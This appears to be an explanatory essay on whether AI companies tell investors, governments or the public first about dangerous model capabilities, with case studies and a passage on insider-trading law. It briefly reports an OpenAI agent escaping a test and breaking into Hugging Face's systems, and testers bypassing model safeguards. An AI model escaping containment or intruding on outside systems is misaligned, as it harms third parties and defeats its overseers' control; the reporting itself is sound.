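# Who should learn about dangerous AI capabilities first: investors, regulators or the public

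## What AI companies know before release, and whom they can tell

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train such models, and each works with a new model for weeks or months before its customers can use it. During that time, staff may find a dangerous capability, meaning something the model can do that could cause large-scale harm. The company then has to decide whether and when to tell its investors, a government, a few outside organisations or the public.

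One dangerous capability is finding flaws in software and using them to break into computer systems at scale. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported for Reuters that the Trump administration had settled the details of voluntary tests for this ability. Another is helping people with only basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare the two groups' success rates. An evaluator is a government body or independent organisation that runs such tests.

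### From training run to public release

When a company is about to train an AI model, it knows how much computing power and what data it will use, and roughly when the training run will end. From these it can forecast how capable the model will be, but nobody knows yet whether the model will be very good at breaking into computers.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, which follows, it learns to do things like solve science problems and write code. During pretraining the company can track the loss, which is the average of −log *p* over text kept out of the training data, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each fragment of text that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that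 researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't account for the second stage. At this point our company can expect a strong model, but it hasn't yet found out how well the model can hack.

Outsiders rarely see pretraining loss figures. OpenAI published its figures for 13 models in November 2026, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the years before (0.156 a year against 0.022). The public therefore got the measurement about nine months after the decline sped up, though people could try the released models in the meantime and notice that they had improved.

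The company first learns about the hacking ability itself during testing. Some developers publish safety frameworks that specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, as the Frontier Model Forum explains. Such a framework also makes it easier to establish when the company knew, because at some point someone has to decide whether the model has one of those capabilities.

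Government evaluators may also test models at this stage. The US centre then known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers often hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because a model that refuses to help with an attack may still be able to carry one out. Testing with safeguards on measures what an ordinary user could get from the model, while removing them comes closer to showing what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

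Meanwhile, the company's own staff use the model in their work. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, count a model as internally deployed once it performs "privileged tasks" such as AI research, model evaluation or generating training data. Anthropic, for instance, used Claude Mythos widely in-house late in its development, and reported a fourfold average productivity gain among staff who worked with it. A company learns things from daily use that a short test could easily miss, such as how long the model can work unsupervised, how it fails and how much it speeds up research. The research speedup is both safety evidence and business news, which is a large part of why deciding whom to tell first is awkward.

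Outsiders see very little of this stage. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts AI companies with drug companies, which must submit trial protocols and results to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. Charnock and colleagues note that California and New York have passed laws requiring quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is still unsettled whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use.

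The company may next give some outside organisations, known as trusted partners, access to the model before its general release. With our imaginary model, a partner might be a bank or the maker of an operating system that wants to search its own code for flaws. The company now learns how well the ability works on real systems the company has never seen. A growing number of outsiders also know what the model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual and gated release among a developer's options, on the grounds that different levels of risk may call for different strategies.

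Public release ends most of the company's head start, but the company still has records of how people use the model, unpublished tests, and often a stronger unreleased model. A model can also stop at any stage before release. Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December 2026, ended with three internal models dated August, September and November, none of them released. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 pointed out in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

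### Existence, claims, evidence and access

Readers of that chart learned that three models existed and saw a claim about their general strength, but they got no test results on hacking or weapons and could not try the models. A company can separately disclose that a model exists, make claims about what it can do, share test results, and give access to the model. "The government knew" may therefore mean that an official heard one sentence in a meeting, or that government testers spent weeks with the model.

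Disclosing even the existence of a capability gives rivals useful information. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who conceded that publishing the loss figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent.

Developers can easily make claims about their models that outsiders find hard to check. Charnock and colleagues worry that a developer could tell regulators and the public that an internal model is less risky than it is if no outsider can test what it reports, although they think the written record gives companies little incentive to mislead. A company that is raising money is tempted to exaggerate instead, since a startling capability can make its shares look more valuable.

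An outside evaluator may be free to publish its conclusions but not the evidence behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so even the experts who saw all of it were unsure what it showed. The public has a credible evaluator's conclusions but cannot retrace how METR reached them.

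Access is the most useful thing a recipient can get, because it lets them find things the company missed. Charnock and colleagues give the example of British and American government testers who received non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards and found ways around them. The companies used these findings to strengthen the safeguards. Anthropic plans to go further by embedding outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Access is also the riskiest thing to share, at least for our imaginary model, because whoever can test its hacking ability may be able to use it.

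### What to share before training

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess risks across a model's life, including "before and during training" as appropriate, and to be open with the public about this except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They also promised to give "trusted actors", including their home governments, the information they could not publish. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposes eight kinds of information that companies could share before a training run begins.

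| Information | What outsiders could do with it | Difficulty with publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates of training | Evaluators can plan their work; schools and job centres can prepare | Rivals could guess the release date |
| Computing power | Governments can see whether the run crosses a regulatory threshold | Gives away costs and likely performance |
| Training data, such as biological sequences | Experts can estimate weapons risk | Companies guard their data sources |
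| Expected capability and risk level | Governments can prepare for both | Gives rivals a view of performance |
| Monitoring during training | Governments can check that the company is watching for surprises | Could expose security weaknesses |
| Location, owner and power supply of the computers | Governments can assess the threat of attack | Gives away costs; might help attackers |
| Security measures | Governments can see where a company needs help | Full details would help attackers |
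| Who will test the model, with what time and resources | Evaluators can prepare; others can judge the rigour | Little, since companies publish this after training anyway |

The items are more useful together because computing power, training time, amount of data and expected capability should be roughly proportional, so a government that has all four can notice when one does not fit. Belfield also argues that the burden on companies is small, because they already have the information, and that competition law does not prevent them from telling governments or the public, though privately telling a select group of competitors could raise legal problems.

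On the commercially sensitive items, though, Belfield mostly concludes that costs and benefits "must be weighed" and leaves the weighing to others. The timing is also a limit, because a company has only forecasts before training, and Belfield accepts that training can bring surprises. A government with all eight items would know that a powerful model was coming but might not learn about the hacking ability until somebody tested for it.

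Belfield's scheme has two audiences, the public and trusted actors such as governments. Charnock and colleagues propose a similar split for models that companies use internally, with high-level summaries for the public and sensitive details for regulators and independent evaluators. Neither scheme includes investors, although they often have the most regular claim on a company's attention.

### Investors, governments and the public

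Investors differ widely in their access to information about a company. A venture fund buys a stake in a young company and often gets a board seat or a contractual right to information. A strategic investor also has other business with the company. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and supplied it with computing power, and Amazon and Google have done the same for Anthropic. Such an investor may hear about a new model as a supplier, or try it as a customer, before the company briefs it as a shareholder. (Microsoft is also an AI developer and signed one of the May 2026 testing agreements with CAISI.) Public shareholders, from pension funds to individuals, mostly know only what the company publishes.

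How far these groups differ depends on whether the company is private or listed. A private company negotiates share sales with a limited circle of buyers and tells them largely what their contracts and the negotiations require. Its share price is set when it raises new funding or when shares are sold privately. A listed company's shares trade throughout the working day on an exchange, where strangers can buy them from each other. The company must publish regular accounts and report certain important events, and the law limits what it may tell favoured investors before others. Fraud law applies to both private and listed companies. News about a private company's model can also affect the share prices of listed companies, such as firms that sell security software.

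Government bodies also differ in their interests and powers. A security agency wants to know about a hacking ability so it can protect networks, and it may also want the ability for itself. A financial supervisor worries about banks and markets. US states have their own laws and their own offices to receive reports, such as California's Office of Emergency Services. Evaluators, chiefly the American centre and the UK AI Security Institute, have the staff to test a model but generally lack the power to stop its release.

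The American centre is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It was renamed after President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order on 29 September. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's work as voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations, focused on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

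Telling CAISI can also mean telling other officials, since experts from across the government may join its evaluations, but it does not mean telling the public. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), carried by ABC News, that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and, according to two former officials, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. NIST still lists a draft guide on measuring AI "uplift", open for comment until February 2027, but guidance on how to test is of little help to anyone seeking a particular model's test results.

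The public includes users, who need to know how a model might help or harm them; researchers, who need enough evidence to check the company's claims; and the press, which can quickly spread a warning or a rumour. A company cannot tell the public without also telling criminals and rival companies.

The order matters because each audience can use early knowledge differently. Investors can trade on it or fund the company, though a trader's advantage lasts only until other traders find out. A government can repair its systems, warn hospitals and power companies, or try to delay a release, all of which take time. Members of the public can update their software, change their plans, object, and vote for someone who would handle the matter differently. If they first hear of a model on the day of its release, they can object only afterward, and if the company never releases it, they may never learn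 about it.

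## Who was told first in the known cases

AI companies seldom publish when they told people about an unreleased model. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks, unnamed officials and later company statements. These usually show only that somebody knew by a certain date, and that person may have found out long before. If a news site reports on a Sunday that a company is warning officials, the warnings may have begun the day before or a month earlier.

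### GPT-4, a funding deck and Strawberry

In mid-2022 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, a test for American high-school students, without training it on those particular questions. Gates expected this to take two or three years, but OpenAI did it in a few months. The model was probably an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Gates told the story in an essay, which Prakash (2023) covered a week after the release in *Bill Gates says the ‘age of A.I. has begun’*. SHRM's *The Age of AI has Begun*, a reprint of the essay, dates the demonstration to September 2022, while Business Insider's *'The most stunning demo I've ever seen in my life'* (2023) dates it to August. On either date, Gates saw what the model could do at least six months before the public did.

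It is unclear whether this was a case of an investor hearing first. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, but Gates had left Microsoft's board in 2020 and had been meeting the OpenAI team since 2016, so he may have been shown the model because he knew the team and had set the challenge it had just met. In his account, Gates does not say when Microsoft's executives or any government first saw the model. Passing a biology exam is also not a dangerous capability, though it was early evidence that the next model would be much stronger, which would have interested anyone with money in OpenAI.

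In spring 2023 Anthropic was raising money from investors, and TechCrunch obtained its pitch deck. According to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, which summarises TechCrunch's report, Anthropic planned a model "10 times more capable" than the strongest of the day. It expected to spend a billion dollars over 18 months and to use about 10^25 arithmetic operations in training. In the deck, Anthropic also forecast that such models could begin to "automate large portions of the economy", and that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for others to catch up.

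Potential investors therefore received a forecast with large consequences for everyone else, and the public read it only because somebody passed on the documents. It was still only a forecast about a model nobody had trained, and "10 times more capable" has no agreed unit. Anthropic may also have given officials the same forecast in meetings with no public record, so the deck shows that investors received it before the public, but not whether they received it before governments.

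In the summer of 2024, OpenAI showed American national security officials a reasoning technique code-named Strawberry before releasing a model built on it, according to a person with direct knowledge of the meetings who spoke to The Information. The technique let a model solve mathematics problems it had not seen before. Reuters had already reported in mid-July that Strawberry existed, and OpenAI released the model, o1, that September.

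OpenAI was also seeking investment at the time, The Information reported in a separate article about its plans to launch Strawberry that autumn. OpenAI probably didn't keep its most promising product from potential investors, but that is an inference from its incentives. The fundraising overlapped with the demonstrations to officials, so the timing doesn't show which group saw Strawberry first. The officials clearly saw it before its eventual users did.

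### Claude Mythos before its launch

The record is much fuller for Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed several governments in 2026. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February, after the company's first 24-hour internal review of this kind. Anthropic said in its system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests, that it held the review because early signs during training had worried it. Later tests showed that Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

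About a month later, the public found out by accident. On 26 March, Fortune (2026) reported on a draft blog post that Anthropic had left in a publicly searchable data store, and Anthropic confirmed that "early access customers" were already trying the model. Three days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top government officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year.

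On these dates alone, some customers knew by 26 March and some officials by 29 March. Anthropic's own statements, which vary in wording, put the officials' briefings earlier. A spokesperson said the company had briefed senior officials "prior to any external release" (heise online, *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*). A company official placed the briefings before the "limited release" (Bloomberg report in Miami Herald, *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access*). Anthropic told the newsletter Platformer that they came before it launched Project Glasswing, the programme through which it gave selected organisations the model on 7 April (*Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*).

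These statements make different claims, because the early customers had the model at least twelve days before Glasswing began. If their trial counts as an external release, Anthropic must have briefed officials before it started. If only Glasswing counts, the customers could have had the model before officials were briefed, and all three statements would still be true. To show who was told first, Anthropic would have to give the date of its first briefing and name the early customers, since one of its investors could have been among them.

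By early April, government officials and company executives were discussing AI security together. About a week before Mythos launched, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call on the subject with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, a Wall Street Journal report reposted by the site SarkariForms, describes what appears to be the same call. In that account, Vance worried aloud that models such as Mythos could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and an earlier White House briefing had contributed to his concern.

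Before the launch, Vice President Vance and the head of Google, a large investor in Anthropic, discussed this kind of model on a call. The White House briefing suggests that Vance already knew something about the new models. It is unclear how much Google knew by then, whether as a shareholder, a supplier of computing power or a competitor.

### Briefing and access under Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it would not make this version generally available. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* that Glasswing's named members included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia. About 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model. Members were to search their own systems and open-source code for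 flaws, and Anthropic gave them $100 million in usage credits to do it.

Two of Anthropic's main investors, Amazon and Google, had access to the model on launch day. Anthropic had an obvious reason to include them apart from their investment, because a large part of the world's computing runs on their systems. Apple and Cisco got the same access. Still, engineers at Amazon and Google could test the model on problems of their choosing, while many government bodies had only Anthropic's description of it.

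The most awkward example was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the American agency that helps banks, power plants and other essential services defend their networks. Anthropic said it had briefed CISA, but two weeks after the launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said CISA didn't have access to Mythos. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence and protects classified systems, was using it. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, was reportedly testing it, and the Treasury was still negotiating for access.

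CISA could have learned from a briefing that it should expect more attacks, but not which flaws Mythos would find in a particular water company's software. CISA could perhaps have received findings from Glasswing members, who were supposed to share what they learned with the wider industry, but then it would have depended on the firms it normally advises.

Anthropic did not necessarily shut CISA out. It told Platformer that it had offered to help the government evaluate Mythos, but Platformer wasn't sure the government was accepting. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and Axios could not establish whether turmoil at the agency had slowed its efforts to get the model. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military use of its models, a label the company was fighting in court. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos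 despite blacklist* quotes one official accusing the company of "fear tactics" and of using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government".

That accusation has some merit, because a company in a dispute with one department gains from impressing the others. But a briefing can be both lobbying and a real warning. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) quotes Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, giving the company's position that "the government has to know about this stuff". Clark added that Anthropic would also talk to the government about its next models.

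Some government testers did have access before the launch. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it had given the model to outside groups, "including government organizations", to test for risks such as cyberattacks and weapons. The system card does not name the groups or give dates for their work. Ten days after the launch, neither Anthropic nor the government had said which federal agencies, if any, had received early access, according to the Bloomberg report in the Miami Herald. So it is impossible to say whether the first government tester got Mythos before or after the first investor.

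On the day of the launch, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, passed the warning on to the heads of the largest American banks at a meeting also described in Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*. They urged the banks to use Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems, although the Treasury's own staff could not yet use it. Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and others were soon testing it.

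Other officials had less direct access to information. European regulators had apparently not been kept informed when Anthropic made its announcement, according to Sherwood News. In California, Anthropic's home state, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) issued a bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), three weeks after the launch. The bulletin took part of its description of the model from Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing member that sells security software.

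A company's list of recipients may not include everyone who gets early access, since one Discord chat group used Anthropic's Mythos without an invitation. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* reports that members of the group told Bloomberg they had been using the model since 7 April and were building simple websites with it. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems.

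Over the following weeks Anthropic planned to give more organisations access, and the administration asked it to hold off, according to the Wall Street Journal report. On 2 June the company announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, would get Mythos Preview, according to MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries* (2026). These organisations were as exposed to attack as the first partners and had waited eight weeks longer for the tool.

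The intelligence agencies knew that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems before the public did, and investors probably did not know. The public heard about it on 11 June, when Senator Mark Warner said at a Senate hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed this to the head of the NSA. A US official later confirmed that the model had found vulnerabilities, according to AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Anthropic may have been first to know that Mythos was good at hacking, but the government was better placed to find out what that meant for its own secrets.

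### What investors in the $65 billion round knew

On 28 May Anthropic announced it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. It had chosen the lead investors by 14 May, when The Information named Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia Capital and Altimeter Capital. By then the public had known about Mythos for seven weeks, so these investors did not need a private briefing to learn that it existed or that Anthropic considered it dangerous.

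What Anthropic privately told investors in its Series H round is unknown. Its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) covered revenue, customers and computing power, but not dangerous capabilities. Matt Jacobson of ICONIQ Capital, which co-led the round, discussed growth and the supply of computing power in Semafor's *What’s behind Anthropic’s $65B raise?* (2026). Coatue, another co-leader, gave Mythos as a reason to invest. Its note, quoted by Messina in *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding at $965B post-money valuation*, describes Mythos Preview as a "step change in intelligence level" that was "defining a new frontier for security". Coatue supported this with a public chart from the evaluator METR.

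The hacking ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos appeared in an investor's case for buying its shares. This is consistent with Coatue having only public information, but people who put billions into a company usually ask for more, and they would have had particular reason to ask about release plans. *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation* (Nolan, 2026) reported that, on the day Anthropic announced the round, it also told the public that it expected to bring Mythos-class models to all customers "in the coming weeks". Anyone who had agreed to invest before that day may have heard the plan earlier, but no available account confirms that they did.

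It is harder to tell whether investors were told first in the previous round, which Anthropic closed in February at a valuation of $380 billion. Its staff started using Mythos that same month, and no outsider is known to have heard of the model before the round closed. Early signs of the model's strength had appeared during training, and if Anthropic described them to its February investors, those investors probably knew before governments and the public did. The only evidence that it didn't is slight. Coatue listed Mythos among the things that had changed since the February round, but an investor that had heard about the model in confidence could have written the same sentence.

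Early word of a delay can matter to investors as much as early word of a release. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic announced the delay in November. Any investor who had heard beforehand would have known that sales would start later.

### Fable 5: an investor tells the government

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse for hacking, to the public on 9 June 2026. The events that followed therefore concerned a flaw in a public model, not the existence of a secret one. *The week that changed AI* (Sebastian Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs those events from interviews with more than half a dozen people involved.

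Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a way around its safeguards, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the discovery to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

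The administration contacted Anthropic on Friday and demanded that it fix the problem or withdraw the models. A source familiar with Anthropic said that the demand came without warning and that the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. By that evening, about a day after Jassy's call, the department had imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. Anthropic then switched both models off for all customers. AP reported that Anthropic said the security concern did not justify the government's action. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders asked the administration to reverse it.

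This is the clearest documented case of an investor knowing something before a government. Amazon's researchers found the problem themselves by testing a product that was on sale, and then told Anthropic. The White House and Treasury learned of it next, and the public found out last, when the models disappeared.

Amazon was also Anthropic's main cloud provider and had $5 billion in the latest funding round, so it stood to lose from a shutdown. That evidently didn't stop Jassy from raising the matter, though he may not have expected such a drastic response. The news reached Bessent quickly because Jassy happened to have a call scheduled with the White House that day. A small investor with the same discovery would have had no such call, so this is a poor basis for a warning system.

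Those told first about Mythos also fared best in the episode. Banks and technology firms in Glasswing, which by then had roughly 200 member organisations, kept their access to the older Mythos Preview while everyone else lost the newer models, according to OODA Loop's *Early Users of Anthropic Mythos Still Have Access After US Order*. The administration then allowed more than 100 companies and institutions to use Mythos 5 but did not reveal how it would vet them, DW reported. Anthropic had decided in April who could try its most dangerous model, but by late June the government was making that decision. Fable 5 became available to the public again on 1 July.

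### OpenAI's previews, from GPT-5.5-Cyber to Astra

OpenAI was also showing its models to the administration before release. A spokeswoman said the company had consulted officials before previewing its cybersecurity model GPT-5.5-Cyber that spring, according to the Wall Street Journal report. Two weeks after the Fable 5 order, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that the company would at first offer its newest model only to customers the Trump administration had approved.

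In the weeks before GPT-5.6's wide release in July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told CNBC OpenAI made "many changes" as a result, but he did not say what they were. The officials were therefore influencing what the public would get, as well as hearing about it early. DW quotes Altman as accepting extensive safety testing but disliking "the idea of the government picking the customers".

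OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first that the company rated "critical" for hacking, the level at which it says a model needs stronger safeguards even during development. Later in July, Altman went to Washington to brief policymakers on OpenAI's latest advanced model, which the timing suggests was Astra. He planned to see Bessent and Lutnick, according to Semafor, and was also expected to meet members of Congress. Some legislators would then have learned about the model more than a month before its release, though an expected meeting is weaker evidence than an account of what Altman showed them.

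On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced that an intruder had broken into its systems and that it suspected an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the agent was its own and had escaped from a test, according to an oversight letter published by Rep. Casar's office. The agent had used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not disclosed. It is uncertain whether this second model was Astra. Hugging Face had experienced an unreleased OpenAI model's hacking ability first-hand before the public knew that the model existed, though OpenAI had never chosen to tell it anything.

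Astra then went through the administration's voluntary review, set up under a June 2026 executive order. Altman called the review a "productive process" in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explained that the release began on 3 September with businesses only, so that they could repair their systems before others got the model. It is not known when OpenAI's investors first saw Astra or GPT-5.6. Microsoft, which invests in OpenAI and also supplies computing power, could have known about both models well before a minister or a senator did.

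### The order in each case

Fable 5 is the only known case in which an investor clearly learned of a danger before the government, and that investor, Amazon, discovered it itself. According to Anthropic, officials heard about Mythos before Amazon and Google got it through Glasswing. Even so, both investors could use Mythos while CISA and the Treasury could not. It is unknown whether investors or governments learned first in the cases of GPT-4, the 2023 deck, Strawberry, GPT-5.6 and Astra.

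No company in these cases is known to have briefed investors on a hacking or weapons capability before telling a government. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because companies and investors have little reason to publicise a confidential meeting. Government briefings are more likely to become known because officials talk to reporters, hold hearings and publish letters.

| Case | Investors | Governments | Public | Who was ahead: investors or governments? |
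|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Gates saw a demonstration in August or September 2022; date for Microsoft itself unclear | Date unclear | Release in March 2023 | Unknown |
| Anthropic's funding deck | Received forecasts by spring 2023 | Unknown | Press report in April 2023 | Unknown |
| Strawberry | Unknown | Security officials saw a demonstration in summer 2024 | Press report in July 2024; release in September | Unknown |
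| Mythos: information | Unknown before the call in early April 2026 | Warnings under way by 29 March | Leak on 26 March | Governments, if Anthropic's account is right and no investor was an early customer |
| Mythos: access | Amazon and Google by 7 April | Unnamed testers before 7 April; NSA by 21 April; CISA still without access then | No general release of Mythos Preview | Investors ahead of CISA and the Treasury; otherwise unknown |
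| $65 billion round | Private briefings unknown; lead investors chosen by 14 May | Already briefed on Mythos | Already knew of Mythos | Governments knew of Mythos before the round; order of any earlier investor briefings unknown |
| Fable 5's safeguards | Amazon found the problem between 9 and 11 June | White House and Treasury on 11 June | Model on sale from 9 June; withdrawn on 12 June | Investor |
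| GPT-5.6 | Unknown | Talks in the weeks before wide release | Wide release in July | Unknown |
| Astra | Unknown | Briefings planned for July, followed by a voluntary review | Phased release from 3 September | Unknown |

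## When a dangerous capability counts as inside information

If an AI company tells one investor about a model before the rest, insider-trading law is relevant only if the news is both material and nonpublic. News is material if a reasonable investor would probably take it into account. American courts generally consider it nonpublic until it has reached investors at large and they have had some time to absorb it. Neither condition depends on how much harm the model could do, so a company can't determine whether a finding is inside information by estimating that harm.

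### How American courts define "material"

The American definition of a material fact comes from a lawsuit over a takeover. In 1969 National Industries bought 34% of TSC Industries, put five of its nominees on the board and arranged to buy all of TSC's assets. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued, arguing that the document asking shareholders to approve the deal left out facts about National's control and the deal's terms. An appeals court agreed, reasoning that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important.

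The Supreme Court thought this bar too low. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), it warned that managers afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". It required a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would think the fact important when deciding how to vote. In other words, the fact must have "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information" that shareholders had.

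A fact can be material even if it would not have changed the shareholder's decision. An investor who hears about a model's hacking ability and buys the shares anyway may still have received material information. Timing also matters, because the "total mix" includes what is already public. In early March 2026, when Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos, an outsider would have learned a great deal from hearing that it could break into operating systems, but would have learned almost nothing from it by May, after weeks of headlines.

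The effects of an unreleased model on a company's business are mostly guesswork, though, and the TSC case gave little guidance on uncertain events. The U.S. Supreme Court set the test for those in *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic had publicly denied three times that it was discussing a merger, although it had been in contact with its eventual buyer for two years. Shareholders who had sold before the merger was announced sued. The Court applied the TSC standard to Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, and then had to decide when merger talks that might still collapse become material.

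Basic wanted merger talks to count as material only once the two sides had agreed on price and structure. One argument for this rule was that news of tentative talks would only mislead investors, and the Court answered with an appeals judge's remark that this "assumes that investors are nitwits". The Court rejected any fixed line and said materiality depends on the event's probability and magnitude, given everything else the company is doing. It suggested looking for signs of probability such as board resolutions, instructions to bankers and actual negotiations. For an AI company, similar signs might be a board vote to postpone a release or an urgent call to a government. The magnitude would depend on how much of the company's expected revenue came from the model.

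The justices also found that a merger is just as important to investors when the company has good reasons to keep it quiet. Those reasons bear on whether the company has a duty to speak. Likewise, an AI company may be right to hide a hacking ability from criminals, and the ability may still be material.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a listed AI company worth $500 billion finds that its unreleased model can break into well-defended networks. Its managers see a 30% chance that they will have to hold the model back for six months, and they expect the company to lose 10% of its value, or $50 billion, if they do. Probability times magnitude is then:

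0.30 × $50 billion = $15 billion

That is 3% of the company's value, and most investors would want to know about it before buying. Midway through training, the managers might have put the chance of such a delay at 2%, for an expected loss of $1 billion, or 0.2% of the company's value. If the board later votes for the delay, the probability is close to 1 and the expected loss is nearly the whole $50 billion. The news is then far more important to shareholders, even though the model is no better at hacking.

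The Supreme Court described a balancing test and set no percentage at which a fact becomes material, so multiplying probability by size is only an aid to judgment. It can also mislead when possible gains and losses offset each other. If the same hacking ability also brings a 25% chance of new security business worth $60 billion to the company, the expected gain of $15 billion cancels out the expected loss. Investors would still want to know about both possibilities, and a trader who knew could buy options that pay off if the price moves far in either direction. It is therefore safer to weigh each possible event separately than to add them up.

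### The European definition

Article 7 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation defines inside information as precise, non-public information that relates directly or indirectly to an issuer of securities or to the securities themselves, and that would probably have a significant effect on their price if made public. The effect counts as significant if a reasonable investor would probably base a decision partly on the information. American law is similar in this respect.

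The requirement of precision is less strict than it sounds. A week before the Mythos leak, the Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Finansinspektionen v Carnegie Investment Bank AB* (2026), considered the case of a Swedish bank that held shares in Starbreeze, a video game developer, as security for a loan and was selling them. The bank received an email saying that Starbreeze's chief executive was on the company's list of insiders and could not sell his shares, but giving no reason. The bank paused its sales, resumed them that afternoon and had sold about 16 million kronor of shares by 19 November 2018. Four days later, Starbreeze announced weak revenue and the departure of its finance chief.

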